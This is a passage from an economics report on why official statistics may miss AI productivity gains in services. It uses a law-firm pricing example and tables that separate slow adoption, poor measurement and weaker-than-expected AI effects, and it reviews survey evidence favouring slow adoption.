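A third group of proposals concerns quality. Coyle and Poquiz suggest building indicators from customer ratings and records of how people use a service, and judging public services by their results. If a chatbot gives a patient the same advice they would get at a clinic, measured output may fall even though the patient is no worse off.

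A similar problem can hide productivity gains in services. Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts at $1,000 each. AI halves the hours this takes, and competition halves the price, so revenue falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

| | Deflator records the price fall | Deflator misses the price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Measured real output | unchanged | falls by half |
| Hours worked | fall by half | fall by half |
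| Measured productivity | doubles | unchanged |

A count of contracts per hour would show the gain in both cases. Comparing such counts with official productivity could therefore help distinguish poor measurement from slow adoption. It could also show that AI helps less than people expected, for instance because other steps in the work delay the result.

| What researchers would observe | Slow adoption | Poor measurement | AI helps less than expected |
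|---|---|---|---|
| How much most firms use AI | little | a lot | a lot |
| Countable output per hour at firms that use it heavily | rises | rises | hardly rises |
| Official productivity in industries that use it heavily | rises | hardly rises | hardly rises |

Another test would be to compare industries that use AI equally heavily but differ in how easily their output can be counted. If official productivity rose where output is easy to count, such as parcels delivered, but not where statisticians infer it from revenue, such as legal advice, poor measurement would likely explain the difference.

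The available evidence fits slow adoption best. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI and found that productivity has grown faster in the most exposed ones, such as finance and information. If AI were already having a large effect that the statistics could detect, this gap should have widened, but it has not clearly done so.

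The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured figures showed. The figures may miss real gains, but executives may also overestimate what a new tool has done for them.
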